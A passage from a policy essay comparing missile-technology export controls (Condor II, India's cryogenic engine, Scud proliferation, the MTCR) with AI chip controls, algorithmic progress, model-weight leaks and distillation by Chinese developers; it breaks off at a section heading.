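Lack of money was a large part of why Condor II failed. Iraq was unhappy with the slow progress, suspected its partners of siphoning off funds, and ended its contracts in late 1988. Egypt pulled out the next year. NTI cites an estimate that continuing alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion, at a time when its inflation had reached 40 percent a month.

The flow of foreign expertise stopped more slowly than the MTCR's founders would have hoped. West Germany and Italy were founding members, but almost two years after the regime began, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that help from both countries seemed to be continuing (*3rd World Missiles Linked to German, Italian Firms*). They thought the West German firm MBB was still involved. A temporary American sanction against the Italian firm SNIA also appeared to have failed.

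Criminal charges may have hindered Condor II more than the new rules did. In 1988 American authorities charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket scientist in California, with conspiring to export missile materials for the project. The historian Owen Sirrs, whom NTI quotes, thinks the indictment of Helmy and his associates "broke up the Condor II network". Egypt's president dismissed the defense minister over the affair, and Egypt left the project soon afterward. So American pressure caused some of the loss of partners that made the missile unaffordable.

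Carlos Menem became Argentina's president in 1989, and that September the American government warned him that Argentina could lose credits and funding if it kept the program. The air force wanted to continue, but Menem wanted closer relations with Washington. In August 1990 he canceled the contract with Consen, the European consortium managing the project, and Argentina later sent missile hardware abroad to be destroyed. In 1993 Washington authorized sales of advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems to Argentina.

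The loss of funding probably explains why Argentina couldn't finish the missile soon, and Menem's foreign policy explains why it dismantled the program instead of waiting for conditions to improve. The MTCR helped by giving American diplomats a common standard to cite to European governments. But nobody can tell whether cutting off European engineers would have been enough to stop the program on its own, because the money ran out first.

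The timing also helped. The American official who described the cookbook said that the United States had fortunately brought about Condor's end in Argentina before the cookbook or blueprints were ready. He was crediting his own side, but closing the Argentine factory would have achieved much less once Egypt and Iraq had complete instructions. The Argentine scientists kept what they had learned, and the government planned to transfer them to a new civilian space agency.

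### India's cryogenic engine

The Indian case is the closest thing to a test of supplying hardware while withholding know-how. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which must stay extremely cold. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for a new rocket, the GSLV, to launch communications satellites weighing about two tonnes. According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, ISRO estimated in the late 1980s that developing the engine would take about 15 years and expected imported technology to cut this to six.

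Japan refused to sell its cryogenic engine technology, talks with the United States failed, and India's finance ministry thought the French price was too high. In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract for the engine with Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency. The engine was about 50 times over the MTCR's limit for rocket engines, and a recent change in American law provided for sanctions on companies and agencies that broke the regime's rules. S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO's headquarters, expected the weakened Soviet Union to give in to American pressure, but he later said in an interview quoted by The Week that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me."

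The United States imposed sanctions on both agencies in May 1992. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, a share in the space station and access to the commercial launch market. In July 1993 Russia notified India that it could no longer transfer technology or production equipment. The two sides then renegotiated the deal:

| | Contract of January 1991 | Renegotiated deal |
|---|---|---|
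| Engines ready for flight | 2, with an option on 3 more | 7 |
| Mock-ups for ground tests | None mentioned | 2 |
| Technology | Included | Withheld |
| Production equipment | Included | Withheld |

American officials worried more about the military uses of the technology than about the engines themselves. Armed forces don't use cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles, but experience fitting rocket stages together could help a country build long-range missiles.

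ISRO began developing its own engine and stage in 1994, according to the Lok Sabha's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engines* (2010), a written answer to India's lower house of parliament. The first flight, on April 15, 2010, failed. A flight on January 5, 2014 put a satellite of almost two tonnes into its planned orbit. The government reported in the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014) that India was the sixth country to master the technology and that the engine was as efficient as foreign ones.

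If ISRO had received the technology in 1991 and kept to its six-year forecast, it would have had an engine in 1997, about 17 years earlier than it did. This probably overstates the delay. Space agencies often miss their forecasts, and the GSLV didn't make its first flight until April 2001, so an engine finished in 1997 might have gone unused for four years. But Glavkosmos delivered its engines late, which may be part of why the rocket was late.

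ISRO had forecast that it would need 15 years to develop the engine without foreign help. Counting from 1994, it took 16 years to reach its first flight test and almost 20 to succeed, even though it had Russian engines to look at for much of that time. Having those engines evidently didn't help ISRO finish any sooner than it had expected to without foreign help.

The Russian engines did let India start launching the GSLV almost 13 years before its own engine worked, but only two of the six flights with Russian stages succeeded. The Russian stage caused two of the failures, and Indian booster rockets caused the other two.

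### What clouds the test

Russia withheld production equipment as well as technology, so the case can't show how much of the delay came from missing know-how. India's industry might have struggled to make the engine without the right machines even if Russian engineers had explained everything.

India may also have received some of the know-how anyway. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that Indian space scientists had claimed their colleagues already had drawings of the engine from Russian experts. A minister told parliament that the sale would not include technology, but this doesn't rule out an earlier leak. If the scientists were right, India had both the drawings and the finished engines and still needed two decades to build its own. It would then have lacked production equipment and tacit knowledge.

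Indian engineers already had some experience with cryogenic technology by 1994. A team of seven began work on it in 1971 and built a small engine that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, before ISRO closed the project in 1974. A new study team produced a 15-volume report in the early 1980s, and engineers tested a small experimental engine around 1987–88, by which time they had a plan for a full-size one. The work after 1994 still took 20 years despite this head start, which suggests that the remaining difficulty was in details that study and small-scale tests hadn't covered.

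India had done better with an earlier purchase. In the 1970s, about 35 ISRO engineers spent 100 person-years helping to develop France's Viking rocket engine, and India then built its own version, the Vikas. This is some evidence that working alongside experienced engineers helps. But the Vikas was also easier to build than a cryogenic engine, because its propellants are liquid at ordinary temperatures.

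Funding doesn't clearly explain the delay. Flight International reported that almost half of India's $330 million space budget for 1995–96 went to developing the GSLV. The rocket was a high priority for ISRO, but the sum was small for a large new launcher, and the engine got only part of it. With seven Russian engines on the way, managers may also have felt less urgency about finishing their own.

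ISRO's planners originally wanted to replace the Soviet stage with an identical Indian one. Matching the Soviet engine could have taken longer than building one to the Indian plan, because Indian engineers would have had to work out why the Soviet designers had made their choices. But in 1995 Flight International described India as speeding up work on its own design, so it is unclear how much the attempt to match the Soviet stage delayed the program.

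These complications make it impossible to quantify the value of know-how from this case. The case suggests, however, that a few finished engines are a poor substitute for production equipment and teaching, even for a country with capable engineers.

### Scuds and commercial parts

North Korea and Iran kept their missile programs going under much tighter restrictions than India faced. They had the advantage of starting with the Scud, a simple Soviet missile that about a dozen countries already owned in 1987. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012) recounts that the MTCR's negotiators gave up on stopping the Scud's spread before they announced the regime. Scud technology later became the regime's most difficult problem.

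Egypt's experience shows how much easier this route was. In the 1960s it brought in German engineers to help design missiles, but guidance problems and mismanagement kept the missiles from entering service. Condor II was its second failure with European help. Meanwhile, Egypt sent at least two of its Soviet Scuds to North Korea, which wanted to take them apart and copy them. In return, North Korea gave Egypt technical documents and extensive access to its own Scud production. American officials told the Wisconsin Project that Egypt was producing Scuds itself by the mid-1990s.

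Egypt succeeded with an older, simpler missile and a partner willing to let Egyptians see how production worked. Either advantage alone might have been enough. The Scud agreement gave Egypt both documents and practical teaching, so we can't tell from this case which was more valuable.

Analysts long thought that North Korea had developed its larger missiles mostly by itself after copying the Scuds. They became less sure in 2010, when North Korea displayed the Musudan, which was apparently derived from a Soviet submarine missile. A later study found that even its Scuds and the larger Nodongs depended on Russian supplies and technology. If that is right, North Korea is a weaker example of learning from finished goods than it once seemed. Its success would fit the Bucy panel's view that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it.

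Iran bought Scuds and Nodongs from North Korea, and American diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made rocket parts were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. Experts disagree about how much Iran needed these imports. Karp reports that Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile specialist, believed Iran's own industry was already too advanced for export controls to stop. On this view, imports only sped up Iran's progress.

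Wreckage from the war in Ukraine shows how dependent these programs still are on foreign parts. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) describes what investigators from Conflict Armament Research found in weapons that had landed. They identified more than 290 components from a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024, and all were foreign. They also identified the makers of more than 1,400 parts from 20 Iranian-designed drones, and all but 15 of those parts came from companies outside Russia and Iran. About half of the components they documented in Iranian drones and North Korean missiles carried American brands, though some parts were counterfeit.

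Most of these parts were ordinary electronics. Manufacturers often told the investigators that the parts hadn't been subject to export controls when they sold them. MTCR members have "catch-all" rules for unlisted goods that could end up in a missile, but an exporter can apply them only if it knows or suspects where the goods are going. Distributors may resell a mass-produced chip several times before it reaches a weapons factory.

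This weakens the usual argument that hardware is easier to control than know-how. Officials can watch for a rocket stage, which few firms make and few customers want, but they can't track millions of cheap components with civilian uses. The investigators also saw only what survived an explosion, mostly electronics, so their findings are of little use for judging how well controls work on motors or specialized materials.

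Controls on Russia did change which parts its factories used. In a Russian cruise missile from August 2024, 29 percent of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those made in 2023. Russia had apparently replaced many foreign parts within about two years of the invasion. This evidence comes from only one missile, and Russia started with an electronics industry that North Korea seems to lack.

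### How much the regime achieved

*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) argued that the regime had been far more successful than North Korean and Iranian missile tests made it appear. Spector counted ten states that had both weapons of mass destruction and powerful missiles, including the five established nuclear powers. A few others had only the missiles, and the great majority of countries had neither. Karp's figures support Spector's argument, with roughly a dozen countries considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, compared with four likely candidates in 2012.

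Spector's list of successes includes Condor II, two Brazilian programs and South Africa's missile. He acknowledges that nearly all also had outside causes, such as new leaders, the Soviet collapse and a desire for closer ties with the West. He thinks the MTCR allowed diplomats to use these openings. That fits Argentina well, since Menem had his own reasons to please Washington.

Some of the successes are doubtful. Spector credits diplomacy based on the MTCR's standards with China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp writes that China supplied them in 1992 and 1993. Spector also counts the slower development of India's long-range rockets in the 1990s as a success. The engine dispute held back India's satellite launcher, but India had tested a missile with a range of at least 3,500 kilometers by the time Spector wrote. The MTCR admitted India in 2016 without requiring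 it to give up its large missiles.

Spector counted how many countries had dangerous missiles, while Hayes examined how three determined governments kept making them, so the evidence from Ukraine doesn't refute Spector. The MTCR seems to have worked best on countries that wanted something its members could offer. Brazil, for example, joined after winning American technical help for its space launcher. North Korea had much less to gain from cooperating. Karp concluded that the MTCR could slow such countries but not stop them, and he wanted governments to use the extra time to settle the conflicts behind the programs.

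### Looser rules for drones, and the problem of knowledge

The United States has since loosened its own use of the rules. It had been proposing changes to other members since 2017, and in 2020 it began treating some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour as Category II, which is less restricted. On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports, without the strong presumption of refusal. According to Reuters (2025), the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

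*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) describes the decision as unilateral. An American official said the decision would keep the United States from losing the drone market to Turkey and China. The State Department still considers the risk of proliferation in each case, and Karako complains that the new policy leaves missiles under the old restrictions. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) recounts that Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could later help justify looser rules for missiles.

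Knowledge poses a different problem for the regime because governments have trouble detecting transfers that don't pass through customs. *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, a study by Héau and Brockmann for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, collects cases in which people broke, or may have broken, missile export controls by passing on technology or software. Such transfers have become easier and more common as aerospace companies work with suppliers around the world. In one case, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the American company 3D Systems transferred sensitive aerospace data to a subsidiary in China.

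More organizations now have knowledge that a missile program could use. SIPRI researchers mapped over 600 new space companies in 84 countries, while the MTCR has 35 members. Universities are another source. Banerjee, reporting on the SIPRI study for an Indian newspaper, quotes its finding that China, Iran and North Korea have exploited academic relations. It's unclear how much time these contacts have saved any missile program. The Indian case suggests that teaching can save years, but ISRO's engineers expected organized help from the engine's makers, and a student or a stolen file is likely to provide much less.

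## What AI chips and AI algorithms are worth in terms of each other

Developers can at least roughly convert between AI hardware and know-how, because they can express both as an amount of computation. By contrast, nobody could have worked out how many Russian engineers would have made up for the machine tools ISRO lacked.

The hardware is the chips that do the computation and the equipment for making them. The know-how is training methods, code, and recipes for collecting, filtering and mixing the text a model learns from. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. If better methods let a developer train an equally good model with a quarter of the computation needed in the base year, the developer's algorithmic efficiency is 4, and 1,000 chips do the work of 4,000.

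### The exchange rate

Suppose a rival has k times less compute than the leader and wants to match what the leader can do today. The rival gets no more chips, but its methods improve g-fold every year, so after t years its efficiency is g^t times higher. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t = k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of chips is equivalent to about 1.3 years of algorithmic progress (ln 10 / ln 6). If algorithms improve only threefold a year, it is equivalent to 2.1 years.

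| Rival's chip shortage | Worth at sixfold a year | Worth at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 months | 8 months |
| Fivefold | 11 months | 18 months |
| Tenfold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Hundredfold | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in chips, a tight embargo is very sensitive to leaks. If the leader has 100 chips, cutting the rival from 100 to 10 delays it by 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, and cutting it from 10 to one delays it by another 1.3 years. Nine smuggled chips would therefore undo half of the total delay.

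These years count as a lead only if one side has methods that the other lacks. If both sides use the same published methods, their efficiency rises together, and a rival with a tenth of the chips still has a tenth of the effective compute a decade later. A leader whose secret methods are 1.3 years ahead of its rival's has an advantage equivalent to having ten times as many chips, but it loses that advantage if the rival steals those methods.

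### How fast methods improve

Estimates of g vary widely. Ho and colleagues started with three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of the same generation shared a training recipe, so differences in their scores showed the effect of compute alone. The researchers then credited better methods with the improvement in leading models that compute couldn't explain, which was roughly half of the yearly total. The first two Llama generations implied a gain of four- or fivefold a year, but the third implied twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

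The often-quoted estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper with the same first author. Other well-known estimates are close to it, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is a coincidence. Two of the three estimates it compares concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one, which can fall for different reasons.

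A country that is behind may care more about how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that it will fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily beat them with less. That is a fair objection to using the figure for progress in general, but a rival trying to catch up with a wasteful leader would still benefit.

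The low estimates come from experiments that retrained small models with old and new recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated from small experiments and estimated 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023.

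| Source | What improves | Gain per year | Worth of a tenfold chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models built from public recipes | 1.9× | 3.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published language models | 2.8× | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6× | 1.3 years |
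| MIRI | Reaching an ability that already exists | 20× | 9 months |

The lower figures leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for doing them well. Much of the recent progress has come from this stage, so a figure near the middle of the table seems a somewhat better guide to the last few years.

Patel and Han's result also bears on which know-how to guard. In their experiments, a better way of choosing text was worth three times as much as a clever new model design, which is what many people picture as an algorithmic secret. They caution that careful filtering probably matters less for very large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to train on huge numbers of chips, a benefit their small models couldn't show.

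### Whether chips and methods simply multiply

The exchange rate assumes that a better method multiplies the value of everyone's chips by the same factor, however many they have. Ho and colleagues also assumed this and acknowledged that they lacked the data to test it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked in published results for signs that the factor varies with scale, and judged the effect negligible.

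Gundlach and colleagues trained models to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. When they extrapolated both trends to the size of training runs in 2023, the advantage grew to about 350-fold. Most of the smaller improvements since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size they tested, but together these came to less than tenfold.

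One study attributed 88 percent of the algorithmic gains it could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to the discovery that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Both changes are worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. For a developer training the smallest models, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a twentyfold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

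The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the 350-fold figure depends on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. This makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

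capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the leader has algorithms A = 100 and compute T = 100, for a capability of 10,000. A rival with the same algorithms but a tenth of the compute can use only a tenth of A, so its capability is 10 × 10 = 100, a hundredth of the leader's. Stealing algorithms ten times better than the leader's would leave the rival at 100, because it lacks the compute to use them. Under the simple formula, A × T, the rival would have started at 1,000 and the theft would have brought it level with the leader. In this case, controlling chips would also achieve most of what guarding secrets is meant to achieve.

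Real methods are probably somewhere between the two formulas. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The new methods look about three times as efficient at the larger size and 2.5 times as efficient at the smaller one. So a rival with a third of the leader's compute would lose only a little of a stolen method's value, but the loss could be serious for a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

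The same economics paper suggests another reason for Gundlach's result. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. A country that expects a shortage would look for methods suited to smaller training runs, and might find some that developers with more chips had no reason to seek.

Developers also need chips to find better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer without much compute could discard a good idea. Tadepalli used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research progress depends on experiment compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a rival with the same researchers and a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's rate. If the leader's methods improved sixfold in a year, the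 rival's own research would improve its methods only about 1.9-fold. The shortage of chips would therefore put the rival further behind in know-how every year unless it could copy the leader's methods.

### What the leading developers have disclosed

Developers know their own g much better than outsiders do, but they have mostly not published the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

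Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this does not mean that methods are improving seven times as fast. On the LessWrong forum, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that the acceleration came after OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, part of the acceleration won't last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact, though he doubts it.

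Anthropic answered with its own figures on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressed that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, reproduces the clearest example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on a combined index of benchmarks GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137. o1 differed in that OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. That is know-how, although this training and the longer answers also take compute.

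Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

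About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in three months at typical utilization. That is a lot of chips for a university, but not for a large country under a leaky embargo. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Forum member Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may well have used more.

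Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic can't be sure, because its peers keep their training compute secret. It had some reason to appear efficient, but it was also arguing for a lower regulatory threshold that would cover more of its own models, and McCandlish said the disclosure hurt the company competitively.

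Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The final training run is a small part of a developer's chip use. A rival that already had Anthropic's methods could probably find enough chips to apply them once, but would have had a much harder time discovering the methods itself.

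### What chip controls have done to Chinese AI

The US rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections, and sold it legally in China until the United States extended the rules to cover it in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024.

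According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of owning the chips and, as disclosed in the report, earlier research and experiments, though many news stories presented it as the cost of building the model. The model's size and the amount of training text imply that training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta used more than ten times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, yet V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests.

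Some of that tenfold saving reflects how inefficient the Llama model was, as the commenter on MIRI's figure would point out, but DeepSeek's impressive engineering also contributed. Its engineers activated only a small part of the model for each word, did much of the arithmetic at low precision, and set aside part of each chip to manage traffic over the H800's slow connections. Soviet designers had similarly used extra transistors to work around hardware limits, though DeepSeek had a much better chip.

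In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to data. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a fourfold gap is about nine months of progress. So by Liang's account, Chinese developers were short of both chips and know-how, and the shortage of know-how meant they got less out of each chip.

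DeepSeek still described itself as short of compute after its success. In its report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, the company said the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it had used less compute to train it.

Chinese-made chips had done little to fill the gap by then. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei engineers in its offices, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model.

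Smuggling may have supplied almost as many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips. A single company with 140,000 of them could do several training runs of 10^26 operations each year.

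The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. The exchange rate suggests that chips alone should have put them further behind. In Epoch's 2025 data on large computing clusters, which covered only a fraction of the world's total, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China. A fivefold shortage is worth 11 months at the sixfold rate, 18 months at the threefold rate, and about six and a half months at MIRI's twentyfold catch-up rate.

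The last figure fits the observed gap well, but the twentyfold rate is too uncertain for the match to mean much.

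## Where the weapons-era lessons fail to carry over to AI algorithms

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the American leaders than their supply of chips would suggest, possibly in part because knowledge of AI spreads more easily than knowledge of bombs or mainframes did. If so, the historical cases are a poor guide to how well secrecy will work for AI.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. It argues that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology and has no ingredient like enriched uranium that suppliers can withhold. It also argues that AI's value grows gradually with performance, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't.

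The claim about ingredients seems the weakest. The commentary describes nuclear materials as finite and geographically concentrated, but plutonium and enriched uranium are made in industrial plants, not mined, and Kemp's survey suggests that many countries could build a small enrichment plant. Far fewer could make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production and depends on machines that only ASML makes. AI Frontiers objects that smugglers still get many chips into China and that Chinese companies may learn to make their own. But Pakistan bought centrifuge parts despite export controls, and Iran learned to make them, so neither objection sets AI apart from nuclear technology. The bigger differences concern algorithms and finished models.

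### Stolen models

Soviet engineers needed new factories to use IBM's designs, and Pakistan needed imported parts to use Khan's drawings. A developer that steals a training method also needs hardware, but it can run the method on chips it already has.

Stolen model weights are even more useful because they are a finished product. DeepSeek spent about two months training V3, but the weights take up only about 700 gigabytes. They fit on a portable drive, and one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to run them. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but secret models are files too. Someone who copied one would have the result of the training run and of all the research behind it, and could put it to work within days, whereas Toshiba's milling machines took 18 months to install.

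Model weights have already leaked. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither company could get the copies back. An export license wouldn't have prevented either leak, so keeping weights secret depends mostly on the security of the companies that hold them.

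The recipient of a leaked model doesn't automatically learn how to make the next one. Weights are billions of numbers that reveal little about how the developer chose the training text or which experiments failed. But the recipient can train the model further for its own purposes, which takes much less compute than starting from nothing. Companies already do this legally. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models whose weights are public.

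Controlling chips can still hinder a thief who wants to use a stolen model on a large scale. Eight chips can run one copy of a model the size of V3, but a government that wanted AI to do the work of a million people would need vastly more. Chip controls are less useful against a single dangerous use, such as planning one cyberattack, for which a server or two might be enough.

Switching to another maker's chips can also be difficult, because developers tune their code to particular hardware. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, much as IBM's microcode did not suit the Soviet Ryad computers. But DeepSeek could still run its models on Huawei's chips, which is simpler than training them. A thief without Nvidia chips would therefore have more trouble using a stolen training program than stolen weights.

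AI is probably making it easier to rewrite programs for a different chip. A computer can check the new program by comparing its output and speed with those of the original, and AI has recently made large gains on tasks that can be checked automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Soviet programmers had to translate IBM's software line by line, but programmers in a rival program today can give much of that work to a model.

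### Distillation

The Bucy panel thought that selling a product without instructions passed on very little technology. Selling access to an AI model passes on much more, because a customer can use the model's answers to train another model. In this process, called distillation, the customer collects many answers from a strong "teacher" model, discards the poor ones and trains a "student" model to produce answers like the rest.

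Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents to see how widely Chinese developers do this. Its investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. The earliest project it described was a small one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its o1 model, researchers there reported selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers. They translated these with another OpenAI model and trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples.

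A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. An American company's chips produce that answer, so distillation gives Chinese companies some benefit from chips that they can't legally import.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), their advisory, says the six had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies'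 model development and conclude that it made development significantly faster and cheaper.

China's foreign ministry called the US accusations of distillation unfounded (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). That comes close to conceding that Chinese companies use it too.

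It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither side offered a measurement.

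The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the list is little evidence of how the company first caught up.

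Distilled text can matter even when it is a tiny share of the training data, because developers use it mainly at the end of training, when a few thousand good examples can noticeably change how a model works through a problem. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of a percent of the total.

Distillation seems to explain only part of DeepSeek's success. Training on one model's answers can improve another model's ability to solve mathematics problems or fix programs, but it can't show a developer how to manage thousands of chips with slow connections, which was a large part of DeepSeek's achievement. Reuters also noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. The Bucy panel's rule still holds for the methods of making a model, but anyone who can buy access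 to the model can copy many of its skills.

A developer that distills a rival's models could still overtake that rival, because it can catch up cheaply and spend what it saves on its own research. Fujitsu copied IBM's architecture and still had gate arrays before IBM did. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a company that did nothing but distill. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

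Companies can limit distillation by withholding part of the product. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen examples less useful. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes that governments restrict who may query the best models, what they may ask and how much. A company can also prevent distillation of its best model by not letting anyone outside the company use it.

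### How long a method stays secret

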